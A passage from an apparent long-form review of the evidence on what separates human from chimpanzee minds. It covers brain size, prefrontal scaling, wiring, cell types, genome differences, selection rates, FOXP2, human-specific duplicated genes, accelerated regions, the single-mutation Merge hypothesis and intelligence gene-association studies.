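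Herculano-Houzel suggests that mental ability may rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it may jump once the number passes a critical point. She notes that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and people about three times as many as gorillas. The increase from baboons to gorillas did not produce anything like science, and baboons did about as well as great apes on the tests in the previous section. So either the increase from gorillas to people crossed a threshold, or something other than the number of neurons also changed.

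Some larger animals are a problem for any explanation based on neuron numbers alone. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel thought an African elephant's brain might have about 23 billion neurons. When her team counted them in 2014, they found 257 billion, three times the human number. Almost all were in the cerebellum, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex, so she could still argue that cortical neurons are the ones that matter. But in the same year Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the usual human figure. They used a different counting method, which may explain some of the difference. If the estimate is even roughly right, having many cortical neurons is not enough to produce technology, though whales may also lack it because they have no hands and can't make fire under water.

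### Whether the front of the brain grew more than the rest

Many researchers have expected that if any part of the human brain's layout is unusual, it is the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that people use for planning and self-control. In the early twentieth century the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it covers up to 29 per cent of the human cortex. According to the review *The prefrontal cortex*, his figures were 17 per cent for chimpanzees and 11.5 per cent for rhesus monkeys.

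Later researchers disagreed about whether the frontal lobes, or the prefrontal cortex within them, are unusually large in humans. Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues found that the frontal lobe takes up a similar share of the cortex in humans and great apes. But the frontal lobe also includes areas that control movement, so this result could hide growth in the prefrontal part. Robert Barton and Chris Venditti analysed measurements from many species in 2013 and concluded that human frontal lobes are no larger than expected from the size of other brain regions. Jeroen Smaers and colleagues instead compared the prefrontal cortex with areas for vision and movement, and found that the prefrontal cortex had grown exceptionally large in humans.

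Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. By Donahue and colleagues' measurements, the main visual area is 1.9 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, the main area for movement 1.4 times, and the prefrontal cortex 4.5 times. The human prefrontal cortex therefore looks disproportionately large when compared with the visual area, but much less so when compared with the whole cortex, which is 3.8 times as large and includes other areas that also grew a lot.

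Donahue and colleagues used the arrangement of cells to decide where the prefrontal cortex begins. They found that the prefrontal cortex made up 21 per cent of the cortex's grey matter in people, 17 per cent in chimpanzees and 13 per cent in macaques. They describe the human prefrontal cortex as disproportionately large, which is true in the sense that its share is the largest of the three. But its share may rise in any primate whose brain gets bigger. The cortex's grey matter increases 3.9-fold from macaques to chimpanzees and 3.8-fold from chimpanzees to people, and the prefrontal share rises by four percentage points each time. If the trend from macaques to chimpanzees continued, people would have about 120 cm³ of prefrontal grey matter, which is more than the 105 cm³ they have.

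By contrast, people have about a quarter more prefrontal white matter than the same kind of trend predicts, 52 cm³ rather than about 41 cm³. A line through two species is a very rough guide, and Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that three species are too few to show whether people are exceptional. But Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, scanned 46 animals and people from 11 primate species and also found that prefrontal white matter showed the largest difference between humans and other primates.

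The extra white matter could mean that the front of the human brain has more long-distance connections, which would be a change in architecture. It could also mean that the fibres are thicker or have more branches, and measuring the total volume can't distinguish these possibilities.

The human prefrontal cortex looks ordinary when researchers count its neurons instead of measuring its volume. Mariana Gabi and colleagues reported in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) that the region holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons both in people and in other primates. Donahue and colleagues object that Gabi's team marked off the region with a straight cut near the front of the brain, which leaves out much of the prefrontal cortex, especially in people. They add that neurons in this region have more branches and connections than neurons elsewhere, so their number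 is a poor measure of what they can do. This objection is reasonable, but *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* reports the same pattern of extra branching in chimpanzees.

### The wiring

A bigger brain would need some new wiring even if its design stayed the same. In primates, the number of cortical neurons that send a fibre through the white matter grows only as *N*^0.841, where *N* is the total number of cortical neurons. Doubling *N* therefore increases these long-distance connections by about 79 per cent, and a larger share of the brain's communication becomes local. Some differences in how human and chimpanzee brains are organised may result from size alone.

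The best-known difference that size does not obviously explain is in the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking language areas at the front and side of the brain. In 2008, James Rilling and colleagues compared it in people, chimpanzees and macaques, using scans that track how water moves along fibres. In people, the bundle reached far into the temporal lobe, including areas that deal with the meaning of words. This extension was much smaller or absent in the other species. Joanna Sierpowska and colleagues reported in 2022 that the human bundle also has stronger links to the parietal lobe, near the top of the brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* adds that Broca's area, at the front end of the bundle, is about six times as large in people as in chimpanzees, while the cortex as a whole is 3.8 times as large.

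In 2019, Dirk Jan Ardesch and colleagues used brain scans of 57 people and 20 chimpanzees to compare wiring across the whole cortex. The two species shared most of their connections. The connections found only in people mainly linked areas that combine several kinds of information, and they contributed a lot to integrating the network as a whole.

These results are the best anatomical evidence for a change in architecture. They fit the idea from the section on evolutionary psychology that a mind could improve a great deal if its existing parts exchanged more information. But chimpanzees already have a smaller version of the bundle. Researchers also infer the path of fibres from the movement of water in the scans, and this method can miss thin bundles or confuse bundles that cross. Nobody knows how much a chimpanzee would gain from having these connections.

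### The cells and their genes

Humans might also have types of brain cell that chimpanzees lack. In 2011 Yudkowsky thought there was perhaps one such type. Researchers can now sort cells into types by measuring which genes are active in each cell.

In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared cell types and gene activity in part of the temporal lobe of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two species of monkey. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had very similar cell types, in similar proportions and layers, and differed more from the monkeys than from one another. Only a few hundred of the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes had a pattern of activity found only in humans. But gene activity in neurons had changed faster in the human lineage than in the chimpanzee lineage.

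The prefrontal cortex looks similar in humans and other primates. In 2022 Shaojie Ma and colleagues found 109 types of cell there that humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets all share, and five that at least one species lacks. One type, an immune cell rather than a neuron, was present only in humans. In 2023 Emre Caglayan and colleagues found that humans had fewer mature cells of the type that insulates nerve fibres, and more immature ones, than chimpanzees and macaques.

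So there is little sign that evolution gave people a new kind of neuron. This makes the more dramatic versions of the few-insights view less plausible, but it doesn't show that the changes were unimportant. A few hundred genes could alter how strongly neurons connect or how quickly they learn without creating new cell types. All this tissue also came from adults, so a difference that mattered only while the brain was growing could have disappeared before the tissue was collected.

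### What a bigger brain buys

Primate species with larger brains tend to do better on mental tests. In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues combined many experiments and found that overall brain size predicted a species' performance better than brain size relative to body size.

*The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) describes similar evidence from the wild. Simon Reader's team searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of 62 primate species using tools, inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, deceiving one another and extracting hidden food. Species that did one of these things frequently tended to do the others frequently too. A single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, and species with larger brains scored higher on it. This favours a general improvement over a set of specialised ones, at least among living primates.

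Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues then used the link between ability and brain size in 68 living species to estimate the abilities of 68 extinct ones. The largest rise in estimated ability came in the human lineage within the past ten million years. But they calculated these estimates from skull size, so the rise largely reflects the growth of the brain and can't be independent evidence that this growth made our ancestors cleverer. They also cite an earlier analysis in which primates' general ability had changed much faster than their brain size. That would suggest a species can become cleverer without a bigger brain, although noise in the records of behaviour could make ability appear to change faster than it did.

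In the largest experiment of this kind, in 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species, including birds, rodents and elephants. In one test, an animal had to reach food in a clear tube by going round to the open end, without first bumping into the side. Species with larger brains tended to do better. Elephants were an exception, and in Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain* Herculano-Houzel suggests that they may have too few neurons in the prefrontal cortex. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube test to ravens, whose brains weigh about 14 g, and they did as well as chimpanzees. Ravens and chimpanzees both pass this test so easily that it can't reveal much about what separates chimpanzees from people.

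Brain size also predicts test scores among people, but only weakly. In 2022, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues reviewed many studies and estimated the correlation at about 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Simon Cox's team found 0.28 in the UK Biobank, a very large British health study. At these values, brain size accounts for 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in scores.

Even this link could come partly from family background, since a prosperous childhood may improve both growth and schooling. One way to check is to compare siblings. Early studies that did this were small and found no clear link, but in 2019 James Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 in a sample of about 1,000 people. This makes it more likely that a larger brain helps a little.

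Extending the human figures to chimpanzees greatly understates the gap between the two species. Suppose that human brains average 1,350 g, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 130 g. A chimpanzee's brain is then about 7.3 standard deviations below the human average. With a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, each standard deviation corresponds to 3.6 IQ points, so a person with a brain that small would be expected to have an IQ of about 74. People with an IQ of 74 can usually hold a conversation, tell stories and do many kinds of paid work.

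The calculation can't show why. Size might matter much more across species than within one, because a whole species can evolve to make use of its larger brain. Or most of the gap might come from changes in wiring, or from culture. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying patterns across species to individuals, and applying patterns among individuals to species is no safer. But the human data do rule out the simplest size argument, that every extra gram of brain adds a fixed amount of intelligence.

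### What similar anatomy can hide

Anatomists have found that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in having longer connections, more prefrontal white matter and some changes in gene activity. They have not found the large architectural difference that Hanson told AI Impacts could change his mind. On its face, this favours Hanson's view.

However, the evidence would look much the same if a small change to the brain's algorithms had made a great difference. The process that mattered might take up very little of the brain, as Hanson's comparison with software implies. The scans are also very coarse. Donahue and colleagues' scans of people divided the brain into cubes 0.7 mm wide. At the average density of the human cortex, each cube contains about 10,000 neurons, with tens of millions of connections between them, and the scan reduces these to a few measurements. If neurons in one species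 strengthened a connection after a single experience and neurons in the other needed ten, the two brains could have the same volume, layout and major bundles of fibres, but one animal would learn much faster. Penn and colleagues suggest that human neurons fire in time with one another in a different way, which would be just as hard to see.

This argument has limits, because people could use it to explain away any failure to find a difference. A large piece of new machinery would need space, cells and genes, and researchers would probably have noticed some of these by now. They could still have missed a physically small change, such as a new rule for forming or strengthening connections. Yudkowsky would call such a change a deep improvement in design, while Hanson might call it a modest adjustment that happened to make culture possible.

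Finer maps should help. In 2024 a team led by Jeff Lichtman and Viren Jain published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 150 million connections. Comparing it with an equally detailed map from a chimpanzee would be a much better test than comparing scans, though a map of dead tissue would not show directly how the connections change when the animal learns.

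## Genetic differences between the two species

If human neurons follow a slightly different rule from chimpanzee neurons, and people inherit that difference, its cause must be in their DNA. Geneticists can now list nearly every difference between the two genomes, including those whose effects are too small to show on a brain scan. But the list has tens of millions of entries, and most of them probably have nothing to do with the mind.

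### Counting the differences

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, each written as a letter, and a human genome has about three billion of them. In *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (2005), the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium compared human DNA with that of a chimpanzee called Clint. It found about 35 million places where a single letter differs, and about 5 million where one species has letters that the other lacks. Where the two genomes line up, 1.23 per cent of the letters differ. Some of these differences are ordinary variation within each species, so the consortium estimated that 1.06 per cent or less of the letters differ between all humans and all chimpanzees.

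The familiar claim that people share 99 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees is based only on single-letter changes. Varki and Altheide, in *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, put the difference at about 4 per cent by also counting insertions and deletions, which add up to some 90 million letters. Yoo and colleagues compared complete ape genomes and found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another. Much of this is repetitive DNA, which is hard to line up and which earlier methods could not read properly.

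These figures differ so much because they measure different things. An accidental copy of a stretch of 100,000 letters is one event, but it adds as many letters to the total as 100,000 separate single-letter changes.

The human lineage also doesn't stand out for how much its DNA changed. Yoo and colleagues found about 42 million letters of duplicated DNA that only humans have, compared with 70 million for gorillas and 100 million for orangutans. They also looked for the regions that had changed fastest in each of four primate lineages. The human lineage had 3,268 of the 13,128 they found, almost exactly a quarter. So the gap between humans and chimpanzees must depend on which changes occurred rather than on their number.

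### Why most of the differences do nothing

Most mutations have no effect on survival, and some of these spread by chance until everyone carries them, which is called fixation. A population of *N* individuals has 2*N* copies of each DNA letter, because everyone has two. If each copy mutates with probability μ per generation, 2*N*μ new mutations appear at that letter in each generation. A mutation with no effect has a 1 in 2*N* chance of being the copy from which all copies eventually descend. Multiplying 2*N*μ by 1/(2*N*) shows that these mutations reach fixation at a rate of μ per letter per generation, regardless of population size.

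In humans, the mutation rate μ is about 1.2 in 100 million per letter per generation. Across three billion letters, that gives about 36 fixations per generation, or 9.4 million in 260,000 generations. The two lineages together would have gained about 19 million differences this way. Many of the remaining 16 million probably began as variants in the ancestral population before it split. Chance can therefore account for most of the differences, and the consortium also attributed most of them to chance.

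Less than 2 per cent of the genome consists of instructions for making proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. According to Science News' *Chimps to People*, at most 3 million of the differences lie in those instructions or in other parts of the genome with a known function. The two species' proteins are very similar. The consortium found that 29 per cent are identical and that a typical protein differs in only two amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Usually, one of those changes happened in the human lineage and the other in the chimpanzee lineage.

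Biologists knew that human and chimpanzee proteins were very similar long before anyone could read a whole genome. King and Wilson (1975), in *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees*, concluded that the main biological differences must come from mutations that affect when, where and how strongly genes are active. Brain and liver cells have the same genes but use them differently, partly because stretches of DNA near each gene act as switches. A mutation in a switch could keep brain cells dividing for longer in the embryo without changing the liver, whereas a mutation that alters the protein itself would affect every organ that uses it.

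King and Wilson reached this conclusion by elimination and could not identify the mutations responsible. Yoo and colleagues think biologists have since overemphasized regulation. They stress duplicated stretches of DNA, which can contain whole new genes, and name four such human gene families that experiments have linked to growth at the front of the brain. The two explanations overlap, because an extra copy of a gene often works by raising the amount of a protein or by interfering with the original gene. Under either explanation, evolution can work by adjusting existing parts without adding new kinds, which fits the finding that humans and other apes have nearly the same types of brain cell.

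### What selection had time to do

Natural selection must have produced some of the differences, and two standard formulas that Yudkowsky uses in his argument about evolution help show how many it could have produced. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers an advantage *s*, so that they leave 1 + *s* times as many surviving offspring as others. Its chance of reaching fixation, or spreading to the whole population, is about 2*s*. Most helpful mutations disappear early because their few carriers happen to leave no offspring. A mutation that survives this early period takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach fixation, where *N* is the population size.

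A mutation with an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 100,000 has a 6 per cent chance of reaching fixation, and if it does, it takes about 768 generations, or 19,000 years, to spread. About 340 such mutations could have spread one after another in the 260,000 generations since the split. Many mutations can spread at once, so the total could be much higher.

A mutation with a very small advantage, such as *s* = 0.0001, has only a 0.02 per cent chance of fixation, and would take about 230,000 generations to spread, nearly all the time available. Yudkowsky infers that each of the mutations behind human intelligence must have brought a worthwhile benefit. He takes this as evidence that evolution had not run into steeply diminishing returns as brains improved.

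But *s* measures a mutation's effect on the number of offspring, and the link between offspring and intelligence may have changed over time. Yudkowsky accepts that if people preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer than their rivals, a tiny mental improvement could have brought a large reproductive advantage. The formulas also apply only to new mutations that reach fixation, and selection can raise average ability just by making many existing variants more common.

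The biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1957 that there is also a limit on the total number of replacements selection can drive. While a better variant replaces an older one, individuals with the older one more often die or fail to reproduce. Haldane estimated that these losses typically add up to about 30 times the population size over the whole replacement. If a species can withstand losing a tenth of its number this way in each generation, a replacement takes 300 generations. Our lineage would then have had time for about 870 replacements. It has had roughly 17.5 million single-letter changes, so selection would have driven only about one in 20,000 of them.

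Biologists have disputed this limit ever since, mainly because Haldane treated the losses as extra deaths. In many species most of the young die anyway. If ten are born for every two that the food supply can support, selection can affect which two survive without causing more deaths. One death can also remove many inferior variants at once. John Maynard Smith and John Sved both showed in 1968 that replacements can happen much faster than Haldane allowed if the individuals with the most inferior variants are the ones that fail to survive or reproduce. A variant that was already fairly common when it became useful can also spread with fewer deaths.

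Later estimates suggest that our lineage did exceed Haldane's rate. In 2008 Adam Boyko and colleagues estimated that selection had fixed 10 to 20 per cent of the amino-acid differences between humans and chimpanzees. If each of our roughly 20,000 proteins changed once on the human lineage, selection would have fixed 2,000 to 4,000 of those changes, not counting any in switches. The estimate is uncertain, and many of the clearest cases involve the immune system or reproduction, with no obvious connection to the brain.

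Even Haldane's 870 replacements would be compatible with each of the three views of the gap. They could easily include ten deep changes or several hundred small ones. A thousand new mental modules would be much harder to explain with so few replacements if each module needed dozens of new mutations of its own.

### Mutations that depend on one another

The order in which mutations have to happen may constrain evolution more than their total number does. Suppose mutation B is useful only to individuals who also have mutation A. Sexual reproduction keeps separating the two, so B's chance of spreading depends on how common A is in the population. If 1 per cent of individuals have A, and B gives those individuals a 3 per cent advantage, B's average advantage is only 0.03 per cent and its chance of fixation is 0.06 per cent. Once 90 per cent have A, B's chance of fixation rises to 5.4 per cent.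 A mutation C that needs both A and B is unlikely to spread until both are common.

B also has to occur before it can spread, and this can take far longer than the spread itself. In a population of 100,000, a particular change to a particular DNA letter happens about once every 1,250 generations. If such mutations give an advantage of 3 per cent, only 6 per cent of them escape early loss, so a successful one appears about once every 21,000 generations. At that rate, there has been time for a chain of only 12 steps since the two species split.

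If any of 100 different mutations would work at each step, the wait falls to about 200 generations, and there would have been time for about 270 steps. In a population of 10,000, closer to the usual estimate for our more recent ancestors, each wait would be ten times as long. The calculation is rather too strict, because B may already be present as a harmless rare variant and can begin to spread before A has finished spreading. But it shows why selection can make hundreds of independent adjustments in the time it needs for a fairly short chain of dependent ones.

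Yudkowsky uses this to explain why human brains still look so much like chimpanzee brains. Our ancestors may have been under much stronger selection for mental ability than other apes were, but stronger selection mostly allows more changes to happen at the same time. It does much less to speed up the evolution of a complicated new organ whose parts depend on one another.

This counts against large new mechanisms, such as the scope syntax Cosmides and Tooby propose, if they had to be built from nothing. It is less of a problem for the many-small-gains view if most of the gains are independent, or for the few-insights view if the deep improvement was a small change to a complex mechanism that apes already had.

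### FOXP2 and the search for a language gene

For several years, the best candidate for a single important change was in a gene called FOXP2. About half the members of a British family, the KE family, had severe trouble with speech and grammar, and in 2001 Cecilia Lai and colleagues traced these problems to a mutation in this gene. The gene's protein, which controls the activity of other genes, differs between humans and chimpanzees in two amino acids. According to the review *FOXP2*, one of these changes also occurred independently in some carnivores and bats, so that change alone can't have given people speech.

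Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported in 2002 that the human version of the gene FOXP2 seemed to have spread within the past 200,000 years, which would place it close to the origin of our species. They looked for signs of selection in the surrounding DNA. A variant that spreads quickly carries neighbouring DNA with it, which removes most of the older variation nearby. New mutations then appear there but stay rare for a long time. An unusual number of rare variants is therefore a sign of recent selection, but population growth also produces many rare variants.

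Enard's team had data from 20 people and only three short parts of FOXP2. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, repeated the test on the whole gene in hundreds of genomes. The signal of recent selection reappeared when they pooled African and non-African genomes in about the same proportions as the earlier study, but not when they tested the two groups separately, so it apparently came from mixing populations with different histories.

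A recent origin was already doubtful, because Neanderthals and their extinct relatives, the Denisovans, had the same two amino-acid changes. Atkinson and colleagues point out that those lineages split from ours at least 600,000 years ago. Their test for older selection was inconclusive, so the changes may still have been useful to an earlier ancestor.

The changes do seem to affect the brain. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* describes experiments in which researchers gave mice the two human amino acids. This altered how the mice learned, as well as the branching of their neurons and the flexibility of their connections in circuits that link the cortex to deeper parts of the brain. In 2014 Christiane Schreiweis and colleagues found that such mice were quicker to turn a route through a maze into a habit. Speech depends on practised sequences of movement,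 so the changes might have helped our ancestors to speak.

The KE family shows only that speech needs a working FOXP2 gene. A car with a broken fuel pump won't start, but that doesn't mean the pump makes it faster than other cars. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* found no link between common variants of the gene and language ability in 812 people.

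### Duplicated genes that alter the growing brain

Some of the strongest candidates are genes that no other living ape has in working form. Copying errors created them from parts of older genes. Researchers have tested several by adding them to animals or removing them from human tissue.

SRGAP2C came from an incomplete copy of the gene SRGAP2, probably between two and three million years ago. Its protein blocks the protein that the original gene makes. In 2012 Cécile Charrier and colleagues switched SRGAP2C on in mouse neurons. The spines on those neurons, tiny projections that receive signals from other neurons, matured more slowly and became more numerous, which made them look more like human ones.

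In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported that mouse neurons with SRGAP2C received more connections from other parts of the cortex and responded more reliably when something touched the animal's whiskers. The mice were also better at learning to tell textures apart. This is good evidence that one genetic change can alter a brain's connections and improve learning. However, the mice were tested on only one kind of task, and the same change might have done less for an ape whose cortex was already much larger.

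The NOTCH2NL genes affect how many neurons a brain produces. In an embryo, progenitor cells multiply before they turn into neurons, so the longer they multiply, the more neurons they produce. Two teams reported in 2018 that NOTCH2NL delays the change into neurons. Ian Fiddes and colleagues removed the genes from human organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, and the progenitors matured sooner. Ikuo Suzuki and colleagues increased the activity of NOTCH2NL in human progenitors, which then multiplied for longer and eventually produced more neurons.

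People who lack the part of chromosome 1 that contains these genes often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones. This fits the experiments, but the same part of the chromosome contains other genes, so the cause is not certain.

ARHGAP11B began as a partial copy of another gene about five million years ago. A change to one DNA letter then altered how cells read it and gave its protein a new ending of 47 amino acids. In 2015 Marta Florio and colleagues added the gene to mouse embryos. The gene increased the number of progenitors, and in about half the cases the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice, began to fold.

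In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys whose brains have few folds. By about day 100 of a pregnancy that normally lasts some 150 days, the fetuses had a larger and more folded cortex than usual, with more progenitors and more neurons in its upper layers. The team ended the pregnancies then because it was concerned about the gene's possible effects on the animals' behaviour after birth. The experiment therefore shows that the gene can enlarge a primate's cortex, but it didn't test whether the monkeys would have been more intelligent.

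In 2021 Lei Xing and colleagues reported that mice with ARHGAP11B kept their larger cortex into adulthood and did better on tests of memory flexibility, a hint that the gene can affect cognition as well as brain size. Experiments on organoids bear more directly on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In 2022 Jan Fischer and colleagues found that adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids roughly doubled the number of one important kind of progenitor. Blocking the gene's effect in human organoids reduced the number of these cells to about the chimpanzee level.

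The date of the duplication is a reason for caution, because *Australopithecus* lived after it and still had a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Either the crucial single-letter change came much later, or the gene had little effect until other parts of the system had changed.

Together these experiments make it unlikely that one gene explains the growth of the human brain. Each of the three duplications has a measurable effect, and researchers have closely studied only a small part of the genome. NOTCH2NL and ARHGAP11B mainly affect how many neurons form, and the evidence on brain size suggests that more neurons alone would not be enough. SRGAP2C is a better candidate for a change in architecture, because it alters how neurons connect.

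### Changes that Neanderthals lacked

Other candidates appeared after our ancestors had separated from those of the Neanderthals, when human brains were already large. In 2014 Kay Prüfer and colleagues compared a high-quality Neanderthal genome and a Denisovan genome with the genomes of living people. They found about 31,000 single-letter changes that all or nearly all living people carry but neither extinct group had. Only 96 of them alter an amino acid.

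One of these changes is in the gene TKTL1. Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported in 2022 that mouse embryos given the modern version produced more progenitors than those given the older one. Human organoids with the older version made fewer neurons. The team suggested that modern humans may have had more neurons than Neanderthals at the front of the brain.

Roberto Herai and colleagues objected that some living people carry the older version of TKTL1. Pinson's team replied that it knew this, and that its experiments concerned the developing brain and did not show how much the change affects adults. If people with the older version have no obvious difficulties, they are strong evidence that an otherwise modern mind doesn't need the change, though it might still have a small effect.

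NOVA1, a gene that controls how neurons process the instructions from many other genes, also differs by one amino acid. A search of about 650,000 people's genomes found only six without the modern human version. In 2025 Yoko Tajima and colleagues gave that version to mice. Pups called differently when separated from their mothers, and adult males made different calls to females. The mice seemed healthy.

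This shows that a tiny genetic change can affect how an animal communicates. But calls can change in pitch or pattern without becoming more like language. Mouse calls are also largely inborn, whereas children have to learn words from other people.

### Human accelerated regions

If King and Wilson were right, many important changes should be in the switches that control genes. One way to find them is to look for DNA that hardly changed in other animals over a very long time and then changed quickly in our lineage. Geneticists call these stretches human accelerated regions. Their long stability suggests that they had an important function, and the rapid change suggests that this function may be different in humans.

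Katherine Pollard and colleagues described the most striking example, HAR1, in 2006. Humans and chimpanzees differ at 18 of its 118 DNA letters, while chimpanzees and chickens, whose lineages separated more than 300 million years ago, differ at only two. HAR1 is active in the cortex of human embryos while the cortical layers are forming. Nobody has yet shown what the 18 changes did for our ancestors.

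HARE5 is a region of DNA that raises the activity of a gene involved in brain growth. In 2015 Lomax Boyd and colleagues found that mouse embryos with the human version developed a larger cortex than those with the chimpanzee version. In 2025 Jing Liu and colleagues replaced the mouse's own version with the human one. The mice had a larger cortex and more neurons, and activity in different regions of the cortex was more independent. In human and chimpanzee cells, the team traced the stronger activity of the human version to four single-letter changes.

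HARE5 is one of thousands of such regions. Yoo and colleagues found 3,268 fast-changing regions in the human lineage using a broader search, which didn't require the DNA to have been stable beforehand. Earlier, incomplete genomes had yielded only 1,581. Many of the 3,268 regions are near the starting points of genes that cells keep ready to switch on or off during development.

One of the genes they affect, ADCYAP1, is less active in certain human neurons than in the same neurons of macaques. These neurons help control the movements of speech, and songbirds show a similar reduction in the neurons they use for song. The change might have evolved for the same reason in these two distantly related lineages, but the comparison doesn't show that it improved human speech.

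Fast change can also have causes other than selection. Cells repair damaged DNA in a way that slightly favours some letters over others, and this can spread harmless or even mildly harmful changes through a whole population. Yoo and colleagues' method finds the fastest-changing regions whatever the cause. If the changes in even a tenth of these regions helped the brain, there would be more than 300 improvements, which would favour the many-small-gains view. But researchers have tested too few of the regions in living animals to say whether a tenth is a reasonable guess.

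### Whether one mutation could have produced language

The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky make the boldest claim for a single change. They argue that language rests on one mental operation, Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. "The" and "book" make "the book", which combines with "bought" to make "bought the book", and this can continue without limit.

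Berwick and Chomsky think a mind either has Merge or lacks it. They therefore propose that a single mutation in one person produced it, roughly 100,000 years ago or somewhat earlier, and that there was too little time for several mutations to build it. If they are right, Merge would be an excellent example of the few-insights view, since one change would have transformed what people could think and say.

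The first speaker would have had nobody to talk to, so a mutation useful only for conversation would have had difficulty spreading. Berwick and Chomsky avoid this problem by suggesting that Merge first helped the person who had it to think. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), which they wrote with two colleagues, likewise warns against equating language with communication.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the proposal by separating two probabilities. One is the chance that a mutation with a given advantage occurs at all, and the other is the chance that it then reaches fixation. They considered advantages of up to 1, which would mean that carriers had twice as many surviving offspring as other people. A mutation that good would have had little trouble spreading.

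De Boer and colleagues assumed that helpful mutations become exponentially rarer as their advantage grows, with a probability density of 30*e*^(−30*s*) for an advantage *s*. Under this assumption, about 5 per cent of helpful mutations have an advantage of at least 0.1, but only about one in ten trillion has an advantage of 1 or more. They then simulated populations that gained one improvement after another until their total advantage reached 1. This typically took about 16 improvements, and nearly every simulation included at least one worth between 0.1 and 0.4. The most likely history was therefore a moderate number of medium-sized steps.

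The figure of 30 is a rounded estimate from a small set of virus mutations, and nobody knows how well it applies to people. A more basic weakness is that the simulation lets many small benefits add up to one large one. Berwick and Chomsky deny that this could have happened with Merge, because they think part of it would be useless.

The calculation also assumes that the mutation for Merge brought an enormous advantage from the start, which it may not have. In a population of 15,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 640 generations to spread, and 100,000 years is about 4,000 generations. Several such mutations could have spread one after another in that time, so Berwick and Chomsky's argument from lack of time fails. But a single mutation with a modest advantage could also have spread, and it might have affected the mind much more than it immediately affected the number of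 children. De Boer and colleagues give a good reason to doubt a huge jump in reproductive success, but they don't rule out a large mental change caused by one mutation.

Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, object to inferring that because Merge is one operation, it came from one mutation. Merge describes what the mind does, and an operation that is simple to describe may require complicated biology. Few people would conclude that counting or walking on two legs each came from one mutation, even though half of either is hard to imagine.

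They also doubt that Merge is a single step even as a description. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", one link between a noun and its verb sits inside another. In some Swiss German sentences the links cross, which takes more memory to follow. The ability to handle nested links could have evolved long before the ability to handle crossing ones.

Martins and Boeckx know of no case in which one mutation produced a new behaviour by itself. One mutation could still have completed an ability that many earlier mutations had prepared. If that mutation happened after the split from Neanderthals, it should be among the roughly 31,000 changes on Prüfer's list, unless it was a duplication or some other change that the list leaves out. Nobody has yet shown that any of those changes gave people Merge.

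## Gene-association studies of human intelligence

Geneticists can also look for DNA that affects the mind by comparing people, because people take intelligence tests and millions have had their DNA read. A gene-association study searches many people's genomes for variants statistically linked to a trait. Such studies have found that differences in test scores are highly polygenic, meaning that very many variants each have a small effect. This doesn't show that the human mind itself arose from thousands of small changes, because the studies can detect only variants that differ between people, and most of the changes that separate us from chimpanzees are shared by everybody.

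### From test scores to a list of variants

Researchers used to pick a gene that seemed likely to matter and check whether its variants were associated with higher intelligence test scores. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that the samples were too small and the results did not replicate, with one partial exception. A version of the gene APOE accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in mental ability at older ages, far more than any other common variant. It may have this effect because the gene helps to repair neurons.

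In a gene-association study, researchers search the genome for DNA differences linked to test scores, without guessing in advance which genes matter. They adjust the scores, such as those from a 13-question reasoning test in UK Biobank, for age, sex and broad differences in ancestry. They read each person's DNA at several hundred thousand places where people commonly differ, and use known patterns of inheritance to infer it at millions more.

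Researchers then estimate the effect of one variant at a time. A person can carry zero, one or two copies of it. If people with no copies average 100 points, those with one copy 100.15 and those with two 100.3, the estimated effect is 0.15 points per copy.

Differences this small often arise by chance. If researchers tested 9.3 million variants and accepted any result that chance would produce one time in 20, they would have about 465,000 false discoveries. Geneticists therefore require a result that chance would produce only five times in 100 million, which lets through fewer than one false discovery on average. Even a variant that meets this threshold may not be the cause, because children usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. A variant with a real effect makes its neighbours appear to have one too, so researchers usually report a region of DNA rather than a single variant.

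To predict a trait, researchers add up the effects of genetic variants in a polygenic score, Σ *b*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ is the number of copies of variant *i* that a person carries and *b*ᵢ is its estimated effect. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* points out that they can do this without knowing how any of the variants work. They then test the score on people who were not in the original study.

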